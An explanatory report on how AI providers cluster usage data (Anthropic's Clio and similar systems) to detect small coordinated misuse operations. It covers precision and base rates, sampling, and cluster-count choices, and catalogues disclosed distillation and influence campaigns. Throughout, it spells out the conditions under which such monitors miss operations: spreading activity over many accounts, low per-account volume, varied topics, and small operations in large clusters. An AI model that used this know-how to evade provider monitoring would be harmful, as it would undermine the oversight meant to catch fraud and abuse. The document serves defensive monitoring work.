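# How well clustering of AI usage data detects small, coordinated misuse

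## How providers group conversations, and what coordinated misuse looks like in them

Companies that run AI assistants prohibit uses such as fraud and spam, and much of their monitoring examines one conversation at a time. A classifier, a model trained to tell permitted from forbidden content, scores each conversation. Aggregate monitoring instead looks for misuse across groups of conversations or accounts. The provider groups a large number of conversations by similarity, a language model writes a short description of each group, and staff read the descriptions. One aim is to find operations, which are sets of accounts that one actor runs for one prohibited purpose.

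Some operations are visible only when conversations are grouped. Suppose a seller of fake hotel reviews opens 40 accounts with an AI assistant. One account asks for a short, warm review of a weekend by the sea that mentions the breakfast. Another asks for a review by a couple travelling with a small child. Real guests ask for help with reviews every day, so a moderator who read either conversation carefully would let it pass. But over a week the 40 accounts collect a thousand reviews of the same six hotels, and that repetition is the evidence of fraud.

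Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, call monitors that score one context at a time "structurally blind" to this kind of misuse. They cite a campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, disclosed in 2025. The attackers had about thirty victims, and each task they gave Claude looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

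To use the hotel case as a running example, suppose the assistant handles 10 million conversations a week from 2 million accounts, and each of the seller's 40 accounts sends 25 conversations that week. The operation then makes up 1,000 conversations, or 1 in 10,000.

### The Clio pipeline

Anthropic's system for grouping conversations is the best documented. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage and includes most of the prompts. The tool, originally called Clio, is now called Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 note on the company's announcement (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

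A run begins with a sample of conversations. For each one, the system records several facets, which are attributes such as the task, the language or the number of turns. A simple program can count turns, but for most other facets a language model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it. In the published version, the main question was "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. Another facet was a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation was.

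In the hotel operation, this stage removes the strongest link between the accounts, the names of the six hotels, before any grouping begins. A request for a fake review becomes a line such as "to write a positive review of a stay at a seaside hotel". Tamkin and colleagues list the privacy measures they switch off for safety work, and the rule against proper nouns is not on that list.

Next, a public embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, converts each short answer into 768 numbers, which represent a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The model receives only the answer, not the conversation, so similarities between conversations that the question did not ask about do not affect the grouping. If the question had asked about the user's prompting style, two conversations built on the same template might be placed close together whatever their subject, and so might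 two reviews from the same seller.

The grouping itself uses k-means, a standard algorithm from signal processing. An analyst chooses a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres in the space, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. In symbols, with e_i for the embedding of conversation i and c_j for centre j, it tries to make this total small:

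Σ_i min_j ‖e_i − c_j‖²

The algorithm assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, however badly it fits. It places the cluster centres where they reduce the total most. A small operation's thousand conversations among 10 million contribute very little to that total unless they lie far from everything else, and requests for fake hotel reviews lie close to many genuine requests.

The clusters also don't correspond to natural divisions in the data. Tamkin and colleagues describe the space of conversations as continuous, without well-separated clumps, though they say k-means works surprisingly well for identifying neighbourhoods in it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), written for outside researchers who used the tool, reports that two runs on the same data give different clusters. One topic can split across several clusters because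 the model worded its answers differently, and a single cluster can combine several small topics. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span more than one topic, but each is assigned to only one cluster.

A larger model then labels the clusters. In the published version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 50 random answers from inside each cluster and the 50 nearest answers from outside it, then wrote a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The prompt asked for a name that fits most of the answers, which is sensible for research but makes small operations harder to detect. If the hotel operation formed a tenth of a broad cluster on travel writing, about five of the 50 answers from inside the cluster would come from it, and a correct label would be about travel writing.

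Since a run can produce thousands of clusters, the system arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions and groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to a parent category and renames each parent to match its contents. The process repeats until the top level is short enough to read. In the paper's cost example, 100,000 conversations yield 1,000 base clusters under 100 middle categories and 10 top ones. An operation that fills a base cluster can therefore be two levels below the categories an analyst sees on opening the tool.

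Analysts see the clusters as a tree and a two-dimensional map. Colours on the map can show each cluster's size, growth, share of a given language or average concern score, so someone looking for abuse does not have to read every label. Researchers see only categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic (2026), reporting on a pilot with three outside research groups, concedes that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Authorised safety staff are not bound by the minimum group sizes that apply to research, and they can trace a cluster back to its accounts. They treat a suspicious cluster as a lead, opening conversations and examining the accounts before they decide what to do, as they did with a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam. Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic takes no automated action based on a cluster alone.

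### Other systems on the same pattern

Several other providers run similar platforms, according to *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), though most have published too little for outsiders to rebuild them. One exception is *Urania*, from Google Research (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the sequence of embedding, clustering and summarising but adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Its summarising model sees only a list of each cluster's frequent keywords with random noise added, not the conversations. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also built a simplified Clio, with clusters averaging about 150 conversations.

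Brown and colleagues apply this pattern to requests as they arrive. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion, and the system embeds the request and compares it with the centres of existing clusters. A request close enough to a centre joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one, which k-means with a fixed k does not allow. When a cluster contains several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads them together and judges whether they form one campaign. The system noticeably delays only about 1% of traffic.

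*Hodoscope* (2026) applies a related idea to the recorded actions of AI agents. It compares groups of recordings and highlights the kinds of behaviour that are more common in one group than in another. A person then decides whether the difference is a fault.

### What to count

Each of these systems flags conversations, accounts or clusters, and the basic measures compare what it flags with the actual misuse. Suppose a monitor flags 100 accounts in the week of the hotel operation, and 30 of them belong to the seller.

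| Accounts | In the operation | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,999,890 | 1,999,900 |
| Total | 40 | 1,999,960 | 2,000,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of items that belong to an operation. Here it is 40 in 2 million accounts, or 1 in 50,000. The share of conversations is five times higher, at 1 in 10,000, because each of the seller's accounts sends 25 conversations a week and the average account sends five. A prevalence figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether it counts accounts or conversations.

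Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation, 30 of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the monitor flagged, 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign accounts that the monitor flagged, 70 of 1,999,960, or about 0.0035%. Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the same 70 innocent accounts. The false-positive rate makes the monitor look very accurate, even though those accounts make up 70% of the ones it flagged.

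Recall can also be measured by operation, as the share of all operations active in a period that the monitor flagged. This requires a rule, fixed beforehand, for when an operation counts as found. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by benign conversation. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and refused 1.47% of benign conversations. The best monitor without memory across accounts caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. The comparison is fair because the same rule applies to both monitors, but the 65.8% doesn't measure how much of each campaign the monitor found. Misuse was also much more common in this traffic than in the running example, where benign conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, and Brown and colleagues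 report that their monitor's advantage narrows as the amount of benign traffic grows.

Detection power is the probability that a monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate flags an operation of a given size and dispersion (how thinly it spreads its conversations over accounts). A table for a single week is not enough to determine it. To estimate it, one could set the monitor to raise an alarm in at most one in twenty weeks that contain no operation, then add an operation of 40 accounts with 25 conversations each to each of a hundred different weeks of data. If the monitor flags the operation in 60 of those weeks, its power against that operation is about 60%. That figure would not apply to a seller who spread the same thousand conversations over 500 accounts.

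### Three questions that need separate answers

Saying that a monitor "works" can mean that it detects an operation somewhere in the data, finds the cluster that holds it, or identifies the accounts that belong to it. A monitor can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

Whether an operation exists is a yes-or-no question about a whole body of traffic, so a monitor's performance on it can be measured by detection power and false-alarm rate. A sudden rise in requests for hotel reviews might justify a "yes" without identifying anyone involved. Brown and colleagues use a similar test, counting a campaign as caught if even one of its requests is refused.

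Clio's labels and map are meant to help analysts find the cluster. The relevant measures are the precision of flagged clusters and the recall of operations, and both require deciding how to count mixed clusters. Suppose that all 1,000 of the seller's conversations fall into a cluster of 5,000 on hotel reviews. An analyst who flags it has found the seller's conversations, but four-fifths of the cluster comes from real guests. Anthropic says that its prompts put recall ahead of precision by slightly favouring names that describe harmful behaviour, and that a label may sound more severe than the typical conversation in the cluster. A label that describes abuse is therefore weak evidence that most of the cluster is abusive.

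Investigators usually need evidence from outside the cluster to tell which accounts belong together. Suspending everyone in the hotel cluster would punish thousands of guests, and it might remove only part of the seller's network, because some of the seller's accounts could be in other clusters. Precision and recall by account, as in the table, measure these two errors. High recall with 30% precision is of little use if suspension is automatic, but it may be acceptable if a person checks each of the 100 accounts first.

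### Between one conversation and a mass campaign

Tamkin and colleagues, who developed Clio, call it "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent, because pipeline errors or deliberate evasion could let harmful use go undetected. *Hodoscope* reports a similar limit for agents, noting that a fault that occurs in very few recordings may never form a visible cluster.

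An empty result is stronger evidence that no operation was active when the monitor has higher detection power. If a monitor has 90% power against operations like the hotel seller's, a week without an alarm is fair evidence that no such operation was active. If its power is 10%, it would miss the seller in nine out of ten weeks when the seller was active, so a week without an alarm is almost no evidence that the seller was inactive.

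A single extreme conversation has no similar conversations to be grouped with, so finding it requires monitors that check conversations one by one. A campaign of 500,000 conversations would be 5% of the week's traffic in the running example. If its requests were even slightly similar, it would dominate several clusters under almost any setting, and the labels of those clusters would describe it.

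The hotel operation's 1,000 conversations repeat a pattern, which a single conversation can't do, but they are too few to make it nearly certain that they would form their own cluster. With 10,000 clusters, the average cluster holds 1,000 conversations, so the operation could in principle fill one. With 1,000 clusters, the average holds 10,000, and the operation would be at most a tenth of an average cluster. In either case, its conversations might instead be scattered across twenty clusters, 50 in each, among real guests' reviews.

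Anthropic keeps its choice of k secret. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the value could reveal the volume at which Clio would probably fail to identify coordinated behaviour as a distinct cluster. They evidently believe such a volume exists, and their published cases do not show what it is. They describe the spam network as a "large cluster" but do not say how many conversations or accounts it included.

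## Establish how rare the misuse is, and what that does to precision

The rarer an operation is, the more innocent people a monitor flags for each real offender, so anyone judging a monitor first needs an estimate of prevalence. Providers' published records of the operations they have caught are the obvious source, but few entries give the operation's size.

Besides the search-engine spam, Tamkin and colleagues describe two networks found with Clio. In one, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not usually ban an account for a single explicit request, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the other, several high-traffic accounts were reselling access to Claude. The paper gives no counts for either network.

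Later disclosures contain more numbers, mostly about distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Laboratories legitimately distill their own models. Anthropic forbids covert distillation of Claude and doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories reach it through proxy services that run large pools of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns and a dating-app fraud.

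Many of the cases OpenAI publishes are influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, and these appear much smaller. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) mentions only "a small network" of accounts. In a case from February 2026, one main ChatGPT account generated comments that six accounts on X posted, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). OpenAI disclosed a Russian and an Iranian operation on 8 October 2026 without giving the number of accounts, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes.

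| Operation | Accounts | Volume | Period | What linked the activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-engine spam | "many" | "large cluster" | – | keywords on one topic | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Explicit role-play | "many" | "large cluster" | – | identical prompt structure | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Resold access | "several" | "large amount of traffic" | – | – | Tamkin and colleagues |
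| DeepSeek distillation | – | over 150,000 exchanges | – | timing, payment methods | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot distillation | hundreds | over 3.4 million exchanges | – | request metadata | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax distillation | – | over 13 million exchanges | – | metadata, infrastructure | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba distillation | over 3,500 at the peak | over 151 million exchanges | May–July 2026 | one fixed prompt in each request | Anthropic, September |
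| Moonshot relay | 5,380 | almost 300,000 requests | ten days | one proxy network | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek relay and distillation | – | over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July 2026 | technique for extracting reasoning | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu distillation | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in one pipeline | ten days in June 2026 | replayed reasoning text | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi distillation | over 1,500 | over 400,000 exchanges | 20 days in March and April 2026 | replayed user sessions | Anthropic, September |
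| Dating-app fraud | – | about 2.36 million messages | two weeks in April 2026 | one operator's persona instructions | Anthropic, September |
| Comments posted on X | one main account | a batch of comments | – | text matching posts on X | Help Net Security |
| Iranian fake journalists | undisclosed | nearly 100 articles | July 2025–October 2026 | seven invented bylines | CNA |

The table has no row for the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign targeted roughly thirty organisations, but the number of accounts or conversations involved can't be worked out from the number of targets.

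The rows can't be added together because some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and one proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Alibaba's figure of 3,500 accounts is from the campaign's peak, when it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Dividing 151 million by 3,500 would overstate how much each account sent, because one of the campaign's two main pools alone had nearly 5,000 accounts.

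Misuse also varies widely in how thinly it is spread across accounts. At the peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day each. Moonshot's relay averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look normal for an ordinary user. A limit on daily volume could therefore expose Alibaba's accounts and miss Moonshot's. Alibaba also used a fixed prompt, which a clustering system could group if the chosen facet captured it. Moonshot was forwarding questions from its own customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model, so the topics were as varied as the customers.

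### What the published cases leave out

The table includes only operations that were caught. If there are N(s) operations of size s, and each has probability D(s) of being detected, the expected number caught is N(s) × D(s). Suppose there are 100 operations of 40 accounts, each with a 5% chance of detection, and 10 operations of 5,000 accounts, each with a 90% chance. The provider would catch about five small operations and nine large ones. A reader of its report would conclude that most operations are large, although small ones are ten times as common.

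Providers also select which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A provider has little reason to write up another ordinary review-spam network, even if such networks make up most of what it removes.

The way an investigation starts also affects which cases appear. Clustering supplied the lead in the three Clio cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application on altering a virus. Staff traced that request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models. An operation may never appear in a table like this one, however common its type, if no partner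 reports it, no classifier blocks it, and it forms no conspicuous cluster.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Some operations are hard to recognise even for someone who suspects them. The Iranian operators gave ChatGPT English drafts, had it adapt them to particular publications' requirements, and then had it write emails to the editors, according to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*. A freelance journalist might ask for the same help. OpenAI concedes in its report that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where the context determines whether a request is innocent or abusive.

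The provider also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* describes an operation that used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting its website. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of real academics' work. An operation with a large public presence can therefore leave very little in a provider's data.

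Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. In February Anthropic attributed 16 million distillation exchanges to three laboratories, and in September it attributed over 151 million to Alibaba alone. Distillation may well have grown that much, but Anthropic also strengthened its distillation classifiers during the year, and a better detector would count more exchanges even if the amount of abuse stayed constant.

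A provider's own staff can still get a lower bound on prevalence, because they know the total traffic, which these disclosures omit. If they confirm that 40 of 2 million active accounts belong to operations, the prevalence is at least 1 in 50,000. If they believe they find only a fifth of such accounts, their estimate becomes 1 in 10,000. They need evidence for that fraction, which they can get by seeding. Until they have it, they should calculate precision for several plausible values of prevalence.

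### From prevalence to precision

Three quantities determine precision: the prevalence π, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Bayes' rule combines them:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all items that are both bad and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are innocent but flagged. All three quantities must refer to the same unit, whether conversations, accounts or clusters.

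In the running example, 1,000 of the week's 10 million conversations come from the seller of fake hotel reviews, so π is 1 in 10,000. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor would flag 800 of the seller's conversations and 99,990 innocent ones. Precision would be 800 out of 100,790, or about 0.8%, so a reviewer would open about 126 flagged conversations for each one from the seller.

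Better recall would raise precision only slightly, to about 1% even if the monitor caught all 1,000 of the seller's conversations. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% while keeping recall at 80% would nearly double precision, to 1.6%. For half of the flags to be correct at that recall, the monitor could flag only 800 innocent conversations out of nearly 10 million, a false-positive rate of 0.008%.

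The same rule is often easier to use in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = π / (1 − π) × r / f

Here r/f is 80, so a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation belongs to the seller by 80. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so the flag raises them only to about 1 to 125.

An 80% recall is optimistic for this operation, because a monitor that reads one conversation at a time might flag the seller and real guests at the same rate. In that case r equals f, the ratio of r to f is 1, and precision equals the prevalence, 0.01%. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help, because r and f change by the same amount.

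### Why the unit matters

Now suppose that the provider divides the week's conversations into 10,000 clusters of about 1,000 each, and that the seller's conversations fall into five of them, 200 in each. An analyst counts those five clusters as bad. With recall still at 80%, the results depend heavily on what the monitor flags:

| Unit | Bad items | All items | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
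|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1% | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| Accounts | 40 | 2,000,000 | 1% | 32 | about 20,000 | 0.16% |
| Clusters | 5 | 10,000 | 1% | 4 | about 100 | 3.8% |
| Clusters | 5 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 4 | about 10 | 29% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, switching from conversations to clusters seems to make the monitor almost five times as precise, but most of that improvement comes from counting flagged clusters instead of the conversations in them. The four correctly flagged clusters contain 4,000 conversations, of which 800 are the seller's. The 100 wrongly flagged clusters contain another 100,000 conversations, all innocent. The seller's share of the conversations in flagged clusters is therefore 800 in 104,000, still about 0.8%.

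Precision by cluster rose because the analyst counts a cluster as bad even when only a fifth of its conversations are misuse. If the seller's conversations had filled a single cluster, prevalence would have been 1 in 10,000 for clusters as well, and precision would have stayed near 0.8%. If they had been spread over twenty clusters, 50 in each, and the analyst had counted all twenty as bad, prevalence would have been 1 in 500 and precision would have looked better still, even though misuse made up a smaller share of each cluster. Precision by cluster therefore means little without the rule for what counts as a bad cluster, and it should be reported with the share of misuse inside the flagged clusters.

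One gain is a smaller workload, since staff have 104 clusters to examine instead of 100,790 conversations. Investigating a cluster takes longer than reading a conversation, but probably not a thousand times longer.

Grouping can also lower the false-positive rate, because a cluster combines many weak signals. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the seller's conversations and 1% of innocent ones. An innocent cluster of 1,000 conversations would contain about 10 flagged conversations, while a cluster of the same size that included 200 of the seller's would contain about 168. If the classifier's errors were independent, a threshold of 50 flagged conversations would almost never catch an innocent cluster, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be easy to achieve.

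In practice, the errors are concentrated in particular topics. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to examine Anthropic's safety classifiers, they found that these often flagged harmless conversations about résumés, computer security and the combat statistics of creatures in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Conversations on one topic land in the same cluster, so an innocent cluster about the game could easily pass the threshold. An analyst can't derive the false-positive rate for clusters from the rate for conversations and has to measure it directly.

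Counting accounts raises a different problem, because one account may serve many users. Anthropic investigated an account that had helped write a grant application for virus research and found that it was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. The relay had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, while the grant application took about an hour. It could be labelled a bad account or a mostly innocent one, depending on the labelling rule. In a count of conversations, the application would be a tiny fraction of the relay's traffic.

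### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers had this debate more than two decades ago, about systems that search logs for break-ins. The best-known statement is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, which produce a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. A detector that caught both and raised a false alarm for 1 in 100,000 innocent events would produce one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms would be correct. At a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% would be correct. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the site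 would get 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of alarms would be correct.

He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the expected number of intrusions instead of the much larger number of innocent events. By that standard, the 1% rate in the hotel example means about 125 false flags for every correct one.

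Axelsson's argument also depended on how people respond to false alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, after which they may not read a correct one. When he compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best ones came close to meeting it, though he doubted how well their results would carry over to real networks.

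He also calculated the reverse, the probability that an event without an alarm is innocent. It is close to 100% whatever the detector does, because nearly all events are innocent. In the hotel example, even if a monitor never flagged anything, 99.99% of the conversations it passed would be harmless, so that figure is not evidence that a monitor works.

Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective and that choosing ten records as the unit partly avoided the difficult question of what the unit should be. Different detectors and kinds of intrusion might need different units. Clustering has the same difficulty because the algorithm creates the units, and another run may group the data differently.

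### What a second check can restore

His argument is strongest if staff must act on every alarm, but they can instead treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) accepts that hackers are rare among users and that acting on every signal is expensive, but points out that ignoring the signals would make the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set when to respond to signals.

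A more direct remedy is to run a second check, slower and more resource-intensive, on the clusters the first monitor flags. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the bad clusters and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones. If the monitor raises 4 true and 100 false flags, the check leaves an average of 3.6 true flags and 1 false one. Precision rises from 3.8% to 78%, while overall recall falls from 80% to 72%. In the odds formula, the second check multiplies the odds by another 90.

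That multiplication is valid only if the second check wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent clusters that the first monitor has already flagged, which are the most suspicious-looking innocent clusters in the data. If a language model writes an alarming label for a cluster and a similar model then reviews the same conversations, both may make the same mistake. If the second check wrongly confirmed 30% of the flagged innocent clusters, precision would be only about 11%.

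The second check therefore works best with evidence the first didn't use. In its February report, Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts partly by their shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Neither appears in a summary of a conversation's topic, so a topic cluster that looks suspicious by chance is less likely to have them too.

A second check that reads individual conversations more carefully would often fail. In the dating-app fraud, Anthropic found that the operator's instructions looked like an ordinary role-play deployment and that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". A careful human reviewer reading one of those exchanges might clear it, and the check would then discard true flags along with false ones.

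The number of checks a team can make is also limited. If it can investigate 100 leads a week, the 104 flagged clusters take about a week, while the 100,790 flagged conversations would take more than nineteen years. Studying the false flags can reduce the load. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returns to Axelsson's argument and calls for analysing false positives as thoroughly as true ones. In clustered data, a single topic the classifier gets wrong may cause many of the false flags, and correcting the classifier on that topic would remove them together. Neither this correction nor the second check recovers the fifth bad cluster, which the first monitor never flagged.

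## Choose the sample, the features and the number of clusters

Before a monitor can flag anything, someone has to choose how much traffic to sample, how many clusters to make and which attributes to compare. Each choice can reduce the hotel seller's 1,000 conversations from 40 accounts to a few scattered items that no later check will link.

### How much traffic to sample

Suppose an operation has a accounts that send c conversations each, and the sample keeps each conversation with probability p. On average, the sample will contain:

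conversations = p × a × c

accounts with at least one conversation = a × (1 − (1 − p)^c)

The term (1 − p)^c is the chance that the sample misses every conversation from a given account. For the seller, a is 40 and c is 25.

| Sample of conversations | Seller's conversations | Accounts that appear | Accounts that appear at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 100 | 37 | 29 |
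| 1% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A 10% sample loses few accounts because each one has 25 chances to appear. In the 1% sample, nearly every account that appears does so only once, so an analyst can't compare one account's conversations with each other. Prevalence is 1 in 10,000 in every row because sampling removes innocent conversations and misuse at the same rate.

A provider could instead sample accounts and keep everything they send. A 10% sample of accounts would also contain about 100 of the seller's conversations, but they would come from only four accounts. A 1% sample of accounts would miss the seller completely in two weeks out of three. Sampling accounts is better for studying how each account behaves, but a provider is more likely to notice that one pattern spans many accounts if it samples conversations.

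Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude.ai conversations directly for some analyses, which gave each conversation an equal chance of inclusion. For others they sampled individual model replies and kept the conversations containing them, which made long conversations more likely to be included. If they sampled 1% of replies, a conversation with one reply would have a 1% chance of inclusion, and one with ten replies would have almost a 10% chance. Sampling by reply would therefore under-represent the hotel seller, whose requests are short, and over-represent a fraud that depends on long chats.

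Processing costs are a weak reason to keep the sample small. Tamkin and colleagues estimate $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so processing all 10 million of the week's conversations would cost about $4,900. Analysts' time is harder to expand, and more conversations usually mean more clusters to examine.

A provider that can process only a million conversations could sample 10% of one week or 1% of each of ten weeks. If the seller is active for all ten weeks, both samples contain about 100 of the seller's conversations, from about 37 accounts. If the seller is active for only one week, the ten-week sample contains about ten of the seller's conversations.

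### How many clusters to make

The same cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, the million conversations in a 10% sample would make 10,000 clusters. If the seller's 100 sampled conversations all describe one task, they could dominate a cluster and determine its label. An operation of the same size that spread its requests over 20 tasks would have about five sampled conversations on each. Those five would be 5% of an average cluster, and the labelling model would receive two or three of them among its 50 summaries.

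In k-means, a separate centre for a small group is worthwhile only if merging the group with its neighbours would add enough to the total squared distance. That increase depends on both the group's size and its distance from its neighbours. Suppose a small group of m points and a neighbouring large group of n points have centres a distance D apart. If they merge, the new centre lies nD/(m+n) from the small group's old centre and mD/(m+n) from the large group's.

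Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt (2019), in *Analysis of Ward's Method*, state the standard result needed here: moving a group's centre a distance x away from the group's average adds x² to the total for every point in the group. The merger therefore adds

m × (nD/(m+n))² + n × (mD/(m+n))² = mn/(m+n) × D²

The documentation for a data-analysis library, *ELKI* (2019), gives the same formula for scoring mergers in Ward's method, an algorithm that builds clusters by repeatedly making the merger with the lowest score. When m is much smaller than n, the score is close to mD², so the score for absorbing ten conversations is about a tenth of that for absorbing 100 at the same distance.

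Since k is fixed, a centre spent on the small group can't be used elsewhere. Suppose the alternative is to split an ordinary cluster of N conversations into two equal halves whose centres are a distance d apart. By the same formula, the split would save Nd²/4. If the small group's neighbour is also a cluster of N conversations, giving the small group its own centre saves more only when

D > (d/2) × √(1 + N/m)

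The table shows how far away the small group has to be, as a multiple of d.

| Size of the small group | Clusters of 100 | Clusters of 1,000 | Clusters of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations (one task, 10% sample) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 conversations (one task, 1% sample) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| 5 conversations (one of 20 tasks, 10% sample) | 2.3 | 7.1 | 22.4 |

The seller's requests resemble those of real guests, so D is probably small and only the top-left figure looks easy to reach. With broad clusters, k-means would normally group the seller's conversations with those about genuine reviews.

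The required distance depends only on the ratio of N to m, so a smaller sample makes detection harder only if it changes that ratio. If the provider cut the sample from 10% to 1% but kept 10,000 clusters, N and m would both shrink tenfold and the required distance would stay the same. But Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset. If the average cluster stays at 100 conversations, the smaller sample moves the seller from the first row of the table to the second.

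The formula describes the best possible arrangement, but k-means often finds a worse one, depending on where its centres start. If the algorithm picks 10,000 starting points at random from a million conversations, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is among the seller's 100, compared with about 10% for 1,000 starting points. A centre can still move into the group later, but this is not guaranteed.

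Researchers call the resulting bias towards clusters of similar size the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, summarises earlier work showing that a small cluster's centre gradually moves into the region of a large cluster. In a simulation with three groups and a fixed distance between them, *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) found that k-means made fewer errors as the groups became more equal in size. Großwendt and colleagues prove that Ward's method recovers the best clustering if the clusters are far enough apart, and the distance they require grows with the square root of the size imbalance. That distance is about 5 times a cluster's radius when all clusters are the same size and about 30 times when one is 100 times larger than another. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also succeed at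 shorter distances.

Using more clusters than there are real groups is a simple way to separate out the small groups. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) demonstrates this on one large group and two small ones. K-means failed to separate them correctly with three clusters, but with six it isolated both small groups and split the large one into four. The drawback is that staff monitoring AI usage have many more clusters to examine, most of them fragments of ordinary topics.

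Other remedies change the algorithm. Some versions of k-means give extra weight to points in small clusters, but *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) notes that this also increases the influence of outliers. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) compares two rules for restarting small clusters, one based on how many points a cluster has and one based on distance. The distance rule cut the average error of the worst-fitting 0.1% of points by more than 80% on network-traffic records with 4,096 clusters, but by only 3% on census data. The distance rule seems to help when some points lie far from everything else, which is probably not the case for fake hotel reviews.

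Merging clusters afterwards can undo the benefit of a large k. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorted real ChatGPT conversations into 500 clusters per country, then grouped them into ten themes such as "Health/Medical" and "Writing/Creative". That suits a study of how many people ask about health, but someone looking for the hotel seller would have to examine the original clusters.

### What density-based clustering does with small groups

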